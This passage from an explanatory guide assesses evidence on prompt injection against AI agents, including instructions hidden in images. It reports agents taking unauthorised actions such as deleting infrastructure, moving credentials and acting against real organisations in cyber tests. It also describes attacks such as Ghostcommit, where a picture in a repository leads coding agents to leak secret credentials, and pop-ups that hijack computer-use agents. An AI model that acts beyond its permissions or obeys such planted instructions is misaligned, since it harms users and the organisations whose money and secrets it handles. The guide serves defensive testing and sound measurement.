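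No published study appears to have tested these attacks inside clinical software, using the product's own system prompt and image processing, with a doctor also looking at the scan. How often an altered image would lead to a wrong diagnosis in that setting is unknown.

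## Judging results on agents and deployed products

In the medical experiments, a wrong answer could harm a patient only if somebody acted on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake. If the clerk's system could also pay invoices, an instruction in small print might cost the company money before anybody read the system's report.

How often that happens depends on the model, which tools the agent has, what its permissions let it do with them, whether a person has to confirm an action, and whether anyone notices in time to stop it.

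### From an attempted payment to a lost one

For an instruction to pay the attacker, a simple model is

share of doctored invoices that cost money = *t* × *a* × *m*,

where *t* is the share on which the model tries to make the payment, *a* is the share of those attempts that its permissions allow, and *m* is the share of allowed payments that nobody stops. Here are four possible systems, with invented figures:

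| System | *t* | *a* | *m* | Money lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays any account without a check | 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Pays any account after the clerk confirms | 20% | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| Pays only accounts already on file | 20% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Pays any account without a check, using a more resistant model | 2% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

The second and fourth systems lose money equally often, although one model attempts the attacker's payment ten times as often as the other. Two products therefore can't be ranked by a success rate measured on the model alone. *m* is probably the hardest of the three to estimate, because it depends on how carefully a clerk reads the fiftieth confirmation of the day. The third system is safe only against payments to new accounts, so a supplier whose account is already on file could still use an instruction to inflate the total.

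Agents also take actions nobody asked for when there is no attack. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, OpenAI found in its June 2026 tests that GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials, more often than GPT-5.5. A tester who sees a strange payment after an injection therefore still needs the clean baseline to judge whether the injection caused it.

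### Agents that work from screenshots

VPI-Bench, a benchmark by Cao and colleagues, tests agents on working replicas of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. The attacker places an instruction in a pop-up, a chat message or an email, telling the agent to do something like upload or delete a private file. The computers and accounts are set up for the test, so the researchers can check whether the agent carried out the instruction. A person looking at the screen would usually notice the instruction, but Cao and colleagues assume that the user has handed over the task and isn't watching.

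The tests covered two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents, built on Anthropic's software, work from screenshots and can also open files and run commands. Browser-use agents stay inside the browser and can read a page's code as well as its appearance. The injected instruction was in both the code and the visible page, so the browser results don't isolate the effect of text in images.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent attempted the attacker's task, followed by the percentage in which it completed the task. Each figure is the average of three runs.

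| Agent | Amazon | BBC | Messenger | Email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer | 5.6 / 4.4 | 1.1 / 0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer | 47.8 / 31.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| GPT-4o, browser | 100 / 87.7 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |
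| GPT-5, browser | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 100 / 96.5 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |

The abstract gives 51% as the highest rate for computer-use agents. That is a completion rate, and the highest attempt rate was 59%.

On the BBC site, GPT-4o and GPT-5 attempted the attacker's task about equally often, but GPT-4o completed it half as often, apparently because it was less capable. The researchers left a smaller model, UI-TARS, out of the main results because it fell for the attacks but couldn't carry them out. Limited capability is poor protection, since the next model may be more capable, so the attempt rate is probably a better guide to how a product will behave after an upgrade.

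Results can also differ between versions of the same model. On Amazon, the computer-use agent completed 4.4% of the attacks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 31.7% with the newer 3.7. The older model often identified the pop-ups as attacks in its responses. When the attacks came through chat messages and emails, the two versions did about equally badly.

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates of the computer-use agents to Anthropic's defences, which combine training with an extra layer of protection in the agent software. The evidence for this is mixed. When both kinds of agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the computer-use agent did much better against pop-ups but worse on Messenger, where it completed 46.2% of the attacks, compared with 16.7% for the browser agent. The two agents also faced different malicious tasks. Judging by the percentages, Messenger had only 13 cases for computer-use agents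 and 10 for browser agents, so neither result is precise.

The user's request can matter more than any of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.67% when the user asked it only to summarise them. Cao and colleagues explain that an instruction to send something is more plausible when the agent is already writing messages. The table's 56.7% for Gemini and email is the average of these two rates, so a company whose system only summarises invoices would overestimate its risk by using it, and one whose system answers suppliers would underestimate it.

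A warning in the system prompt lowered the rates for some combinations of agent and website and raised them for others. A similar warning had nearly eliminated Kimura and colleagues' attacks on GPT-4V, but in those tests the model only had to answer a question about a photograph.

Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had attempted or completed the task. Their verdicts matched human labels on 98% of attempts and 95% of completions, which is accurate enough to support the large differences in the table but not to distinguish 0% from 4%.

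### Figures in the developers' system cards

The models in VPI-Bench are from 2024 and 2025. Newer figures for computer use come mostly from system cards, the reports in which developers describe their tests of a new model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these success rates for a single attempt against agents using a computer:

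| Model | Extended thinking | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.39% |

With extended thinking, the model reasons longer before it acts. The reduction from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is about 40-fold, and their system cards appeared only two months apart.

The success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat, covering Anthropic's February 2026 card, gives the same 17.8% for one attempt without the safeguards that Anthropic adds around the model. Within 200 attempts, 78.6% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Someone could therefore correctly quote a rate of either 18% or 79% from the same card.

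The smallest number of scenarios that gives both 78.6% and 57.1% is 14, with 11 and 8 successful attacks. If the test had only 14, the safeguards stopped the attacker in three more scenarios. That is encouraging, but it's a small basis for estimating how much the safeguards would help on other tasks.

Readers also have to work out what a percentage is a percentage of. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reports from the June 2026 card that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time with Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% with Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% were a share of scenarios, the test would have needed more than 200 of them, so it is presumably the rate per attempt. In that case, if attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

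1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰ ≈ 56%.

The real share was probably lower, since attempts are rarely independent, but it could still be far above 0.41%.

Anthropic has reported further progress since then. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, it says that resistance to injections in coding, computer use and browser use had improved more since Opus 4.8 than any other area of agent safety. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, notes another improvement. The November card for Mythos 5.2 is the one to start with when assessing a current Claude model. It also has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

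OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 come from several tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August 2026 update to the card, for which OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find successful attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, which come from the user, and an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive through a tool. The cheaper models Terra and Luna did slightly better against indirect attacks, failing against 3.32% and 2.94%. The 0.05% figure doesn't apply to the clerk's company, because an attack in a supplier's invoice is indirect.

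NeuralTrust also quotes two scores from the original June card that differ by attack route. Sol scored 1.000 for attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, but 0.910 for attacks through function calls, the general mechanism for using tools. If these scores are the share of attacks that the model resisted, 9% of the attacks through function calls succeeded. An average over all routes would hide this difference.

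OpenAI describes its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more resistant than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to injection tests.

Anthropic's April card compares Google's models with others, though Anthropic is a competitor. The digest gives results for 14 models on a benchmark called ART. With 100 attempts, attacks succeeded up to 75.6% of the time on Gemini models, the most vulnerable group, and 4.8% of the time on Mythos Preview. The digest doesn't name the Gemini versions, so the comparison can't be applied to a current Gemini product.

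None of these figures covers only instructions in images. Anthropic divides its tests by how people use the agent, and one of its cards has headings for coding, computer use and browser use but none for images. OpenAI's published breakdowns separate direct from indirect attacks and connectors from function calls. Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (July 2026) stated that no vendor published refusal rates for instructions embedded in images. Computer-use results are the nearest substitute, because these agents usually see the screen as a picture, but they can also read files and command output as text. The clerk's company can't tell from a low rate on those tests how the same model handles a scanned invoice.

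### The picture in the software project

On 11 July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City published a demonstration called Ghostcommit. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* identifies their own account as *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it.*

In the demonstration, an attacker proposes a change to a shared software project, and the change includes a PNG picture containing an instruction. Nothing happens when the project accepts the change. Later, a developer asks a coding agent for an unrelated feature. The agent reads the picture and copies the project's secret credentials, such as passwords for other services, into the new code in disguised form. If the developer then publishes the code, the attacker can recover them.

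Hyrax, which sells code-review software, reports ten runs each. Two coding tools, Cursor and Google's Antigravity, leaked the credentials in every run with Claude Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude Code refused every time, with every model the researchers tried in it. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet leaked the credentials in the first two tools but refused in Claude Code.

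These runs show why a result applies to a particular configuration of model and tool. A coding tool controls which files the model receives, what the system prompt includes about them and what the model may do. Hyrax and Malwarebytes conclude that the tool matters more than the model. It did in most of these runs, but in Antigravity Claude Opus behaved differently from the other models. It followed the instruction at first, then identified the trick and deleted what it had written. The three tools differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which feature of Claude Code made the difference.

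If all ten runs succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%. If none succeed, it could still be as high as about 26%. These limits apply only to the picture, project and kind of request tested.

None of the accounts of the demonstration mentions a matched version with the same instruction as text, so it doesn't show that the picture made the models more likely to follow the instruction. The picture's main advantage was that reviewers didn't look inside it. The automated reviewer CodeRabbit skips images by default, and Cursor's Bugbot raised no objection. A text file in the project also contained an instruction for the agent to consult the picture. In the paired studies, an instruction in an image had no such support, which may be why it worked less often there.

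A leak also requires the project to accept the attacker's change. Chattopadhyay and Ediga sampled 6,480 proposed changes to 300 very active public projects and found that 73% got in without any substantial review by a person or a program. Unreviewed changes are therefore common, but the 73% figure may not apply to a stranger's change, because many of the sampled changes presumably came from people the projects already trusted.

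After that, the agent has to find valid credentials, and the developer has to publish the code without noticing anything odd. Hyrax recommends keeping long-lived credentials out of the project folder. With that precaution, the model might follow the instructions in the image in every run and still leak nothing useful.

Malwarebytes, Hyrax and NSFOCUS report no reply from Cursor, Google or Anthropic. They also don't give the versions of the coding tools, and GPT-5.5 is the only model they identify by version. Someone who uses Cursor today can't tell from these accounts whether the weakness is still there.

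### How far one success goes

A single leak refutes the claim that a tool never follows instructions in pictures. Such a leak hardly needs a clean baseline for comparison, because an agent is very unlikely to disguise credentials and copy them into unrelated code by accident.

To estimate how often an attack works, readers need to know how many attempts failed. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports a claim by the security company DeepKeep that it could hijack GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 with instructions in images. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker administrator access. The article helpfully names the model versions, but it says only that success rates varied and gives no rates or numbers of trials. Readers therefore can't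 tell whether an attack worked once in 500 attempts or every time. DeepKeep informed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the article includes no response from either.

DeepKeep's technology chief also says that models obeyed instructions in images that they would have refused as text. This may well be true of his examples, but they don't contradict the averages in the paired studies. Even if a model obeys text more often than images on average, an attacker who tries many instructions and keeps those that work only as images will find such examples.

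Results from refused attacks generalise no better than results from successful ones. Three months after Claude Code refused every Ghostcommit attack, the company Forever Security reported hijacking both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with planted instruction files (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). Those files contained text, and the product had probably changed in the meantime, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they show that "Claude Code resists injections" is too broad a conclusion from the July runs.

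Forever had started looking because it found such a file on a customer's computer, with instructions for any coding agent to install a known malicious package. The company says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but couldn't establish how the file got there. This is evidence that somebody is trying these attacks outside the laboratory, at least with text, but not that the attempt caused harm.

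A demonstration is also weak evidence about a product once its developer has announced a fix. The fix may address the underlying weakness or only detect the published file. Repeating the original demonstration can therefore show that the fix has failed, but showing that it works also requires new attacks, like those CAISI helped develop for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

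## Working out how far a result can be generalised

In the Ghostcommit demonstration, the coding tool Cursor leaked a project's credentials in all ten of its runs with Claude Sonnet. These runs prove that an instruction in a picture can make Cursor leak credentials. They also support the claim that it does so nearly every time, but only for that picture, project and kind of request. Claude Code's refusals are evidence against the claim that all coding agents have this weakness.

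### What each kind of claim needs

One genuine success is enough to show that an injection can succeed in some configuration. The tester has to establish that the injected instruction caused the success, usually with a clean baseline, and record the configuration so that others can repeat the trial. Failures on other systems don't weaken the claim.

A claim about a rate also needs a count of failures, and a sample that represents the cases the claim covers. Chouldechova and colleagues explain this with an imaginary drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Predicting survival among other patients requires assuming that the trial's patients resemble them. Calling the new drug better also requires deciding that three-year survival matters more than side effects or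 cost.

A measured attack success rate of 20% estimates the chance of success over some wider set of attacks and documents, under certain conditions, such as the number of attempts allowed. If two studies define the attacks, documents or conditions differently, their rates aren't directly comparable, even with larger samples, just as three-year survival on one drug isn't directly comparable with two-year survival on another.

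Testing cannot prove that all multimodal models are vulnerable, because some model will always be untested, and a single immune model would refute the claim. Such a claim needs an argument about something that all the models share.

### From every model tested to every model

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack agents running 13 leading models. Some attacks succeeded on every model. The success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The competition covered injections in general, not just those in images.)

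Suppose the organisers had drawn the 13 models at random from all models. If a share *s* of all models is vulnerable, the chance of drawing 13 vulnerable ones is *s*¹³, which falls to 5% when *s* is about 79%. The result would therefore be compatible with up to about 21% of models being immune. For the four models in the oncology study by Clusmann and colleagues, the same calculation gives a limit of about 53%.

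Researchers don't pick models at random. Clusmann and colleagues included only models that could name the organ in at least half of their answers. This rule would probably have excluded a model too weak to read the picture, and such a model might also have resisted the attack. Models also resemble each other in design and training, so 13 of them provide less evidence than 13 unrelated systems would. But that resemblance also helps the broad claim. Some attack strategies in the competition worked across several model families, as we'd expect if the weakness has a common cause.

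### The argument from a shared input

The best argument for the broad claim is that models receive instructions and data through the same input. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, for example, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because all it does is predict the next token from everything before it. David C therefore thinks developers may never stop prompt injection completely.

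Clusmann and colleagues also rely on this argument when they call prompt injection a likely "fundamental problem" that goes beyond the models they tested. The argument supports that claim much better than the results from four models do.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument into a proof. They ask whether developers can guarantee that a model's decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, depend only on what untrusted text means and not on how an attacker words or encodes it.

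The proof begins with the vectors that represent text inside a model. If trusted and untrusted text can produce the same vectors, no classifier that sees only the vectors can always tell them apart. With equal amounts of both, its lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both kinds of text produce the same distribution of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. The vectors for untrusted text also influence the model's decisions, since otherwise the model couldn't answer questions about a document. Finally, developers can train a model on only a finite number of wordings, and an attacker can always find others. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee the right decision every time.

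A model might behave correctly even on wordings nobody has tried, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that every model will obey at least one injection. In Pant and colleagues' own small test, two open models refused all five injections. The property in the proof also differs from resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed every injected order, however it was worded, would have the property and still be insecure.

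Images complicate the argument further because the proof starts from the fact that a word has the same initial vector in an instruction as in a document, which isn't true of a word in a picture. Pant and colleagues assume that instruction and document vectors overlap deeper in the model, but they checked this only on text. If a system receives all its instructions as text and all its documents as images, telling the two apart may be easy, but the model could still follow an order in an image, as models sometimes did in the paired studies.

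The proof also applies only to decisions the model makes itself. Pant and colleagues exclude designs whose structure keeps instructions separate from data, and systems in which a separate program decides whether the model may use a tool. An example is a payment system that accepts only accounts already on file.

It is therefore sensible to design a system assuming that its model will follow some injected instructions. But we can't predict from the argument how often it will do so. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each take instructions and data through a single input, yet attacks in the competition succeeded 17 times as often on Gemini.

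### What a zero rules out

None of the seven fixed wordings that Zhang and colleagues tried on GPT-5.4 mini worked in images for any of the 56 combinations in DirectInject. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each of *n* independent cases, the chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a zero, we set this chance to 5%:

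(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 56 cases, the upper 95% bound is 3/56, or about 5.4%. (Without the approximation, it is 5.2%.)

A test of this size can easily miss a weakness. If an attack worked in 1% of cases, there would be a 57% chance of seeing no successes in 56 independent cases. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that reducing this chance below 5% takes 299 cases for an attack that works 1% of the time, and nearly 3,000 for one that works 0.1% of the time.

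Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results. Zero successful attacks in 56 cases are about 20 times as likely if the true success rate is 5% as if it is 10%, so the result is good evidence against the higher rate. But they are only 1.3 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. A small test can therefore provide good evidence against a high success rate but can hardly distinguish between two low ones.

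The bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. When Zhang and colleagues used adaptive attacks on the same 56 combinations, the success rate for images rose from zero to 17.8% on GPT-5.4 mini and to 10.7% on Claude Haiku 4.5, both above the 5.4% bound. This doesn't contradict the rule of three, because the bound came from tests of seven fixed wordings, not adaptive attacks.

Liu and colleagues saw a smaller change on GPT-5-nano. In their main experiment, the model never added the attacker's line when it received page images. In a later experiment, with different wording and the instruction on a separate page, it added an ordinary phrase in 1.13% of trials and a random string in 0.57%. These rates are so low that the model could have had the same rates in the main experiment and still, by chance, never added the line.

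Researchers who study drug side effects have the same difficulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. In a prompt injection test, a count of zero successful attacks may only mean that the instruction never reached the model or that the scoring missed a success.

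### Many trials on few images

The rule of three assumes independent cases, and repeated trials on the same image aren't independent. The oncology study reports 594 attacks on 18 images, an average of 33 per image. If the lesion in one image is unmistakable, attacks on that image may fail every time, so we learn much less from a 33rd attack on it than from an attack on a new image.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

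design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

effective sample size = *n* / design effect,

where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* the average number per image, and *ρ* the correlation between results on the same image. If one result on an image is no help in predicting another, *ρ* is 0. If all the results on each image are the same, it is 1.

With *n* = 594, *m* = 33 and an assumed *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 32 × 0.5 = 17, and the effective sample size is 594/17, or about 35. The 0.5 is purely illustrative and doesn't come from the study's data. Other values give very different answers:

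| Assumed *ρ* | Design effect | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 594 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 141 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 35 |
| 1 | 33 | 18 |

For a success rate near 50%, 594 independent trials would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and 35 would give about 17.

More trials on the same images would barely improve predictions about new images. At a *ρ* of 0.5, even a thousand attacks per image would raise the effective sample size only from 35 to 36, whereas using twice as many images would double it. Repeating the attack is still the right way to learn how often it works on these particular 18 images.

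Clusmann and colleagues partly allowed for this problem by averaging each set of three repeats before testing for statistical significance. They also compared attacked images with clean ones, which should cancel some of the correlation caused by lesions that are always hard to see. But each image was still tested with several injection placements and on all four models.

If a study publishes its individual results, there is no need to assume a value for *ρ*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average while accounting for how similar results are within each group. However, the method needs many groups. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50. The 18 images fall in the range of 11 to 20 groups, where the paper warns that a test meant to give false positives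 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several ways of calculating uncertainty on simulated data of this kind. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups explicitly gave reliable intervals across different sample sizes.

Grouping also makes the zero result on GPT-5.4 mini weaker evidence, because the 56 combinations share only four documents (*m* = 14). If *ρ* were only 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 24, and the upper bound would rise from 5.4% to roughly 12%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in such a formula gives only an approximation. *ρ* can't be estimated from these data because all 56 results were the same.

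Readers should also check what the researchers counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an old model, in which Anthropic flagged 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that were flagged, about 1.2%, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more directly to users because they receive responses.

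### Models, documents and attacks chosen for convenience

A large sample can still be unrepresentative. In the oncology study, the six CT and MRI scans came from university hospital servers, the three ultrasound images from public sources such as Radiopaedia, and the other nine images from Wikimedia Commons. The researchers chose highly suspicious lesions, which made sense for showing that an instruction could hide an obvious cancer. But these images don't represent the mix that hospital staff routinely examine, so the 67-point rise in GPT-4o's miss rate isn't an estimate of the rise in a hospital.

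An attack's overall success rate depends on the mix of documents, even if its rate for each type stays the same. Suppose it succeeds on 40% of exported invoices and 5% of phone photographs (both figures are invented). A test with equal numbers of each would give an overall rate of 22.5%, but a company that receives nine exports for every photograph would face a rate of 36.5%. If a study reports the rate for each type, readers can recalculate the overall rate for their own mix.

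A type of document missing from the test is a bigger problem. If a company tests only exported invoices, even a thousand failed attacks give no upper limit on how often the same attack would work on photographs. Kaur makes this point about harmful requests and gives some evidence that standard tests differ from ordinary use. The requests in two widely used collections were about three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. Kaur notes that this doesn't show how similar the collections are to real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

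The company could get a representative set of documents by drawing a random sample from last year's invoices. It can't sample attacks this way, because attackers choose their wording and can change it after a failure. In the public competition, 8,648 of the 272,000 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, but that rate describes only what those participants tried on those 13 models. A supplier's success rate could be much higher with one good attack, or much lower with an old trick copied from the internet.

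Samples chosen for convenience are more useful for comparisons. The main comparisons in the two paired studies used the same documents and wordings for both routes, and fixed attacks worked at least as well in text as in images on every model. This is fairly good evidence of the usual direction of the difference for similar models and attacks, but there are exceptions. In Liu and colleagues' later experiment, which put the instruction on a separate page, two attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B that used ordinary phrases did slightly better in images, by at most five percentage points. The average size of the difference still depends on which models the researchers happened to choose.

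### Results with a date

Clusmann and colleagues finished testing in September 2024 and published the final paper in February 2025. As of December 2026, the models they tested are more than two years old. Publication takes time, so a new paper often describes models that their developers have already replaced.

The researchers identified the exact versions, such as GPT-4o from 13 May 2024. Others can repeat the test on a dated version as long as the provider offers it. But the researchers did some of the testing through web interfaces, where a company can change the model, the system prompt or the handling of files without telling users. A result for "ChatGPT" with no date or version may describe a configuration that no longer exists. Even when the model version is fixed, the software around it can change, and different services can pass different text from the same PDF to the same model.

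The competition's organisers planned quarterly updates because such results go out of date quickly. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), what appears to be the same competition ran in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and then in April, June, July and August.

An old rate may be too high or too low for current models. Developers often make models more resistant, but Zhang and colleagues showed that harmless training on pictured instructions can make attacks in images more successful. An old result therefore needs retesting, because its age doesn't show which way to adjust the number. A carefully dated claim remains true, however, such as the finding that GPT-4o's May 2024 version missed more cancers when it received certain instructions.

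The left column of the table gives invented examples of overstated claims that might appear in a headline or a sales presentation. The right column limits each claim to what its evidence supports.

| Overstated claim | Claim the evidence supports |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden text makes medical AI miss 89% of cancers. | In 2024, GPT-4o missed 89% of the lesions in 18 selected cancer images when Clusmann and colleagues added instructions, some of them typed, and 22% without them. |
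| GPT-5.4 mini is immune to instructions in images. | Seven fixed wordings all failed in images on 56 combinations drawn from four documents. Adaptive attacks by Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 17.8% of the same combinations. |
| Only 3% of prompt injections succeed. | In one public competition, 3.2% of attempts succeeded across 13 models, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. |
| Every AI system will always be open to prompt injection. | Pant and colleagues give good reason to doubt that training alone can guarantee safety in models that process instructions and data together. A separate program can still block particular actions, and the argument doesn't predict a success rate. |

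## Testing a particular system

The clerk's company can't learn from published rates how often its own system would follow an instruction on an invoice, because no researcher has tested that combination of model, route, system prompt and tools. The company can measure the rate itself by taking published attack instructions and replacing the harmful part with a harmless marker, such as a random string.

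The closest thing to an official procedure is *AI security testing* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security. The steps below broadly follow it and add what is needed for testing with images.

### Permission and a separate copy

The tester needs written permission from the system's owner and should check whether the AI provider's terms allow security tests. The permission should name the accounts, the dates and a person who can stop the test.

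The company must then decide whether to test the live system or a copy. The live system has the real filters and permissions, but a successful injection could pay someone or email a real supplier. A copy is safer but may differ from the live system in ways nobody notices. OWASP recommends using the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and sending test files through the system's own interface so that they pass through its filters. A good compromise is a complete copy with harmless endpoints, such as a payment tool that logs each request without sending money.

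The copy should also have no internet access beyond what it needs to reach the model. In cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents hadn't escaped, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. Those tests didn't involve injected invoices, but a hijacked agent with internet access could do similar damage.

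If the copy lacks a working payment tool, it will make no unauthorised payments and look secure. The tester can catch this by first giving the copy a few ordinary tasks that need each tool.

### The configuration and its routes

A model's name isn't enough to identify it. The small test in Eric's *多模態注入* ("multimodal injection", 2026) used an open model under the label "latest", which can refer to a different model next month. Eric therefore also saved the model's digest, a fingerprint computed from its files, and fingerprints of the test images. Users of a commercial model can't compute a digest, so they should choose a dated version if the provider offers one and record when they ran each test.

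If the provider offers no dated version of the model, the tester should mix clean and injected runs in random order. Otherwise, an update halfway through could affect mostly injected runs, and its effect would look like that of the injection. Repeating a few clean documents at the end helps reveal such a change.

The tester also has to list every way a file can reach the model. For invoices, these might include uploads, email attachments, phone photographs and long bundles, which some services process differently from single pages. Pasting an instruction straight into the prompt is quicker and is fine for learning how the model behaves, but it skips the OCR program and any filters. For systems that search a document collection, OWASP advises sending the test document through the real intake and confirming that its content comes out before checking whether the model acts on it, and that advice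 works here too.

For each route, the tester should save an example of what the model received. If two supposedly different routes produce the same misread digits on the same invoices, both may be using the same OCR transcript.

### Forbidden outcomes and harmless markers

Before the first run, the company should write down what must never happen. For the invoice system, the list could include a marker appearing in the report, a wrong or missing detail, and a payment request the clerk's task didn't call for. Eric added a canary, an invented secret in the model's input that should never appear in an answer.

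A marker is harmless and easy for a program to find, but it doesn't show whether the system would also make an unauthorised payment. A logged request to a fake payment tool is closer to the real damage, but the tool takes more work to set up. For a system that only writes reports, the marker is probably enough. If the system can act, OWASP prefers checking its actions over searching the model's answer.

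OWASP also recommends pairing each test input with its own check. In one of its examples, the input is a request for a person's phone number, and any series of digits in the output counts as a successful attack. On invoices, this check would flag almost every correct answer, because totals and invoice numbers contain digits. Testing clean invoices would reveal the mistake, because they would be flagged as often as the injected ones.

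### Choosing documents and instructions

A random sample of last year's invoices represents the company's work best, but the tester should replace bank details and personal data with invented ones. Generated invoices avoid the privacy problem and are easy to share. CrackedPDFs, Thienpreecha and Subramanian's collection, includes some generated invoices, but all its documents are one page long, come from fourteen templates and contain no scans. If the system does well on generated invoices but badly on a few real ones, the generated set was too easy.

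The company also has to decide how many invoices of each type to include. A sample that matches the usual mix of invoices gives a realistic overall rate but may contain few photographs. Including equal numbers of each type makes the types easier to compare, but the overall rate then needs adjusting to match the company's usual mix. Ten photographs are too few to rule out even a fairly high success rate for that type.

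There are few published sets of instructions to choose from. CrackedPDFs contains hidden text, which tests whether a system reads a PDF's text layer. The standard version of AgentDojo, available in Inspect Evals, uses text. Neither provides scanned invoices, so the company would have to print published instructions on its own invoices, in ordinary legible type.

Published test sets can contain faults. CAISI spent several days improving AgentDojo, partly to fix bugs in its default scenarios. A tester should therefore run a few cases and read the results before running hundreds.

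The instructions used in a test can also be too weak. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. A company should therefore prefer instructions that have worked on a resistant model. It should also run them on an older model known to be vulnerable. If they fail there too, their failure on the company's system is almost no evidence that the system is resistant.

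Even a good published test set only shows how the system handles known attacks. A company whose system can move large sums should also hire specialists to try adaptive attacks.

### Pairs, reading checks and repeated runs

Each invoice needs a clean version and an injected version that are otherwise the same. The clean version can be the original invoice, which shows how often the system fails in everyday use. It can also be a copy with a harmless sentence in place of the injected instruction, which shows whether extra text alone causes errors, for instance by crowding the total. If the instruction asks for a marker that can't appear in the output by accident, the original is usually enough.

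Eric's experiment shows why a test also needs other controls. He made a poster for an invented event and tested four versions five times each: one clean, one with an instruction printed clearly, one with the instruction in faint type, and one with the instruction in accompanying text instead of on the poster. All 20 answers contained a code printed on the poster, so the model had evidently received the picture, but none contained the marker or the canary.

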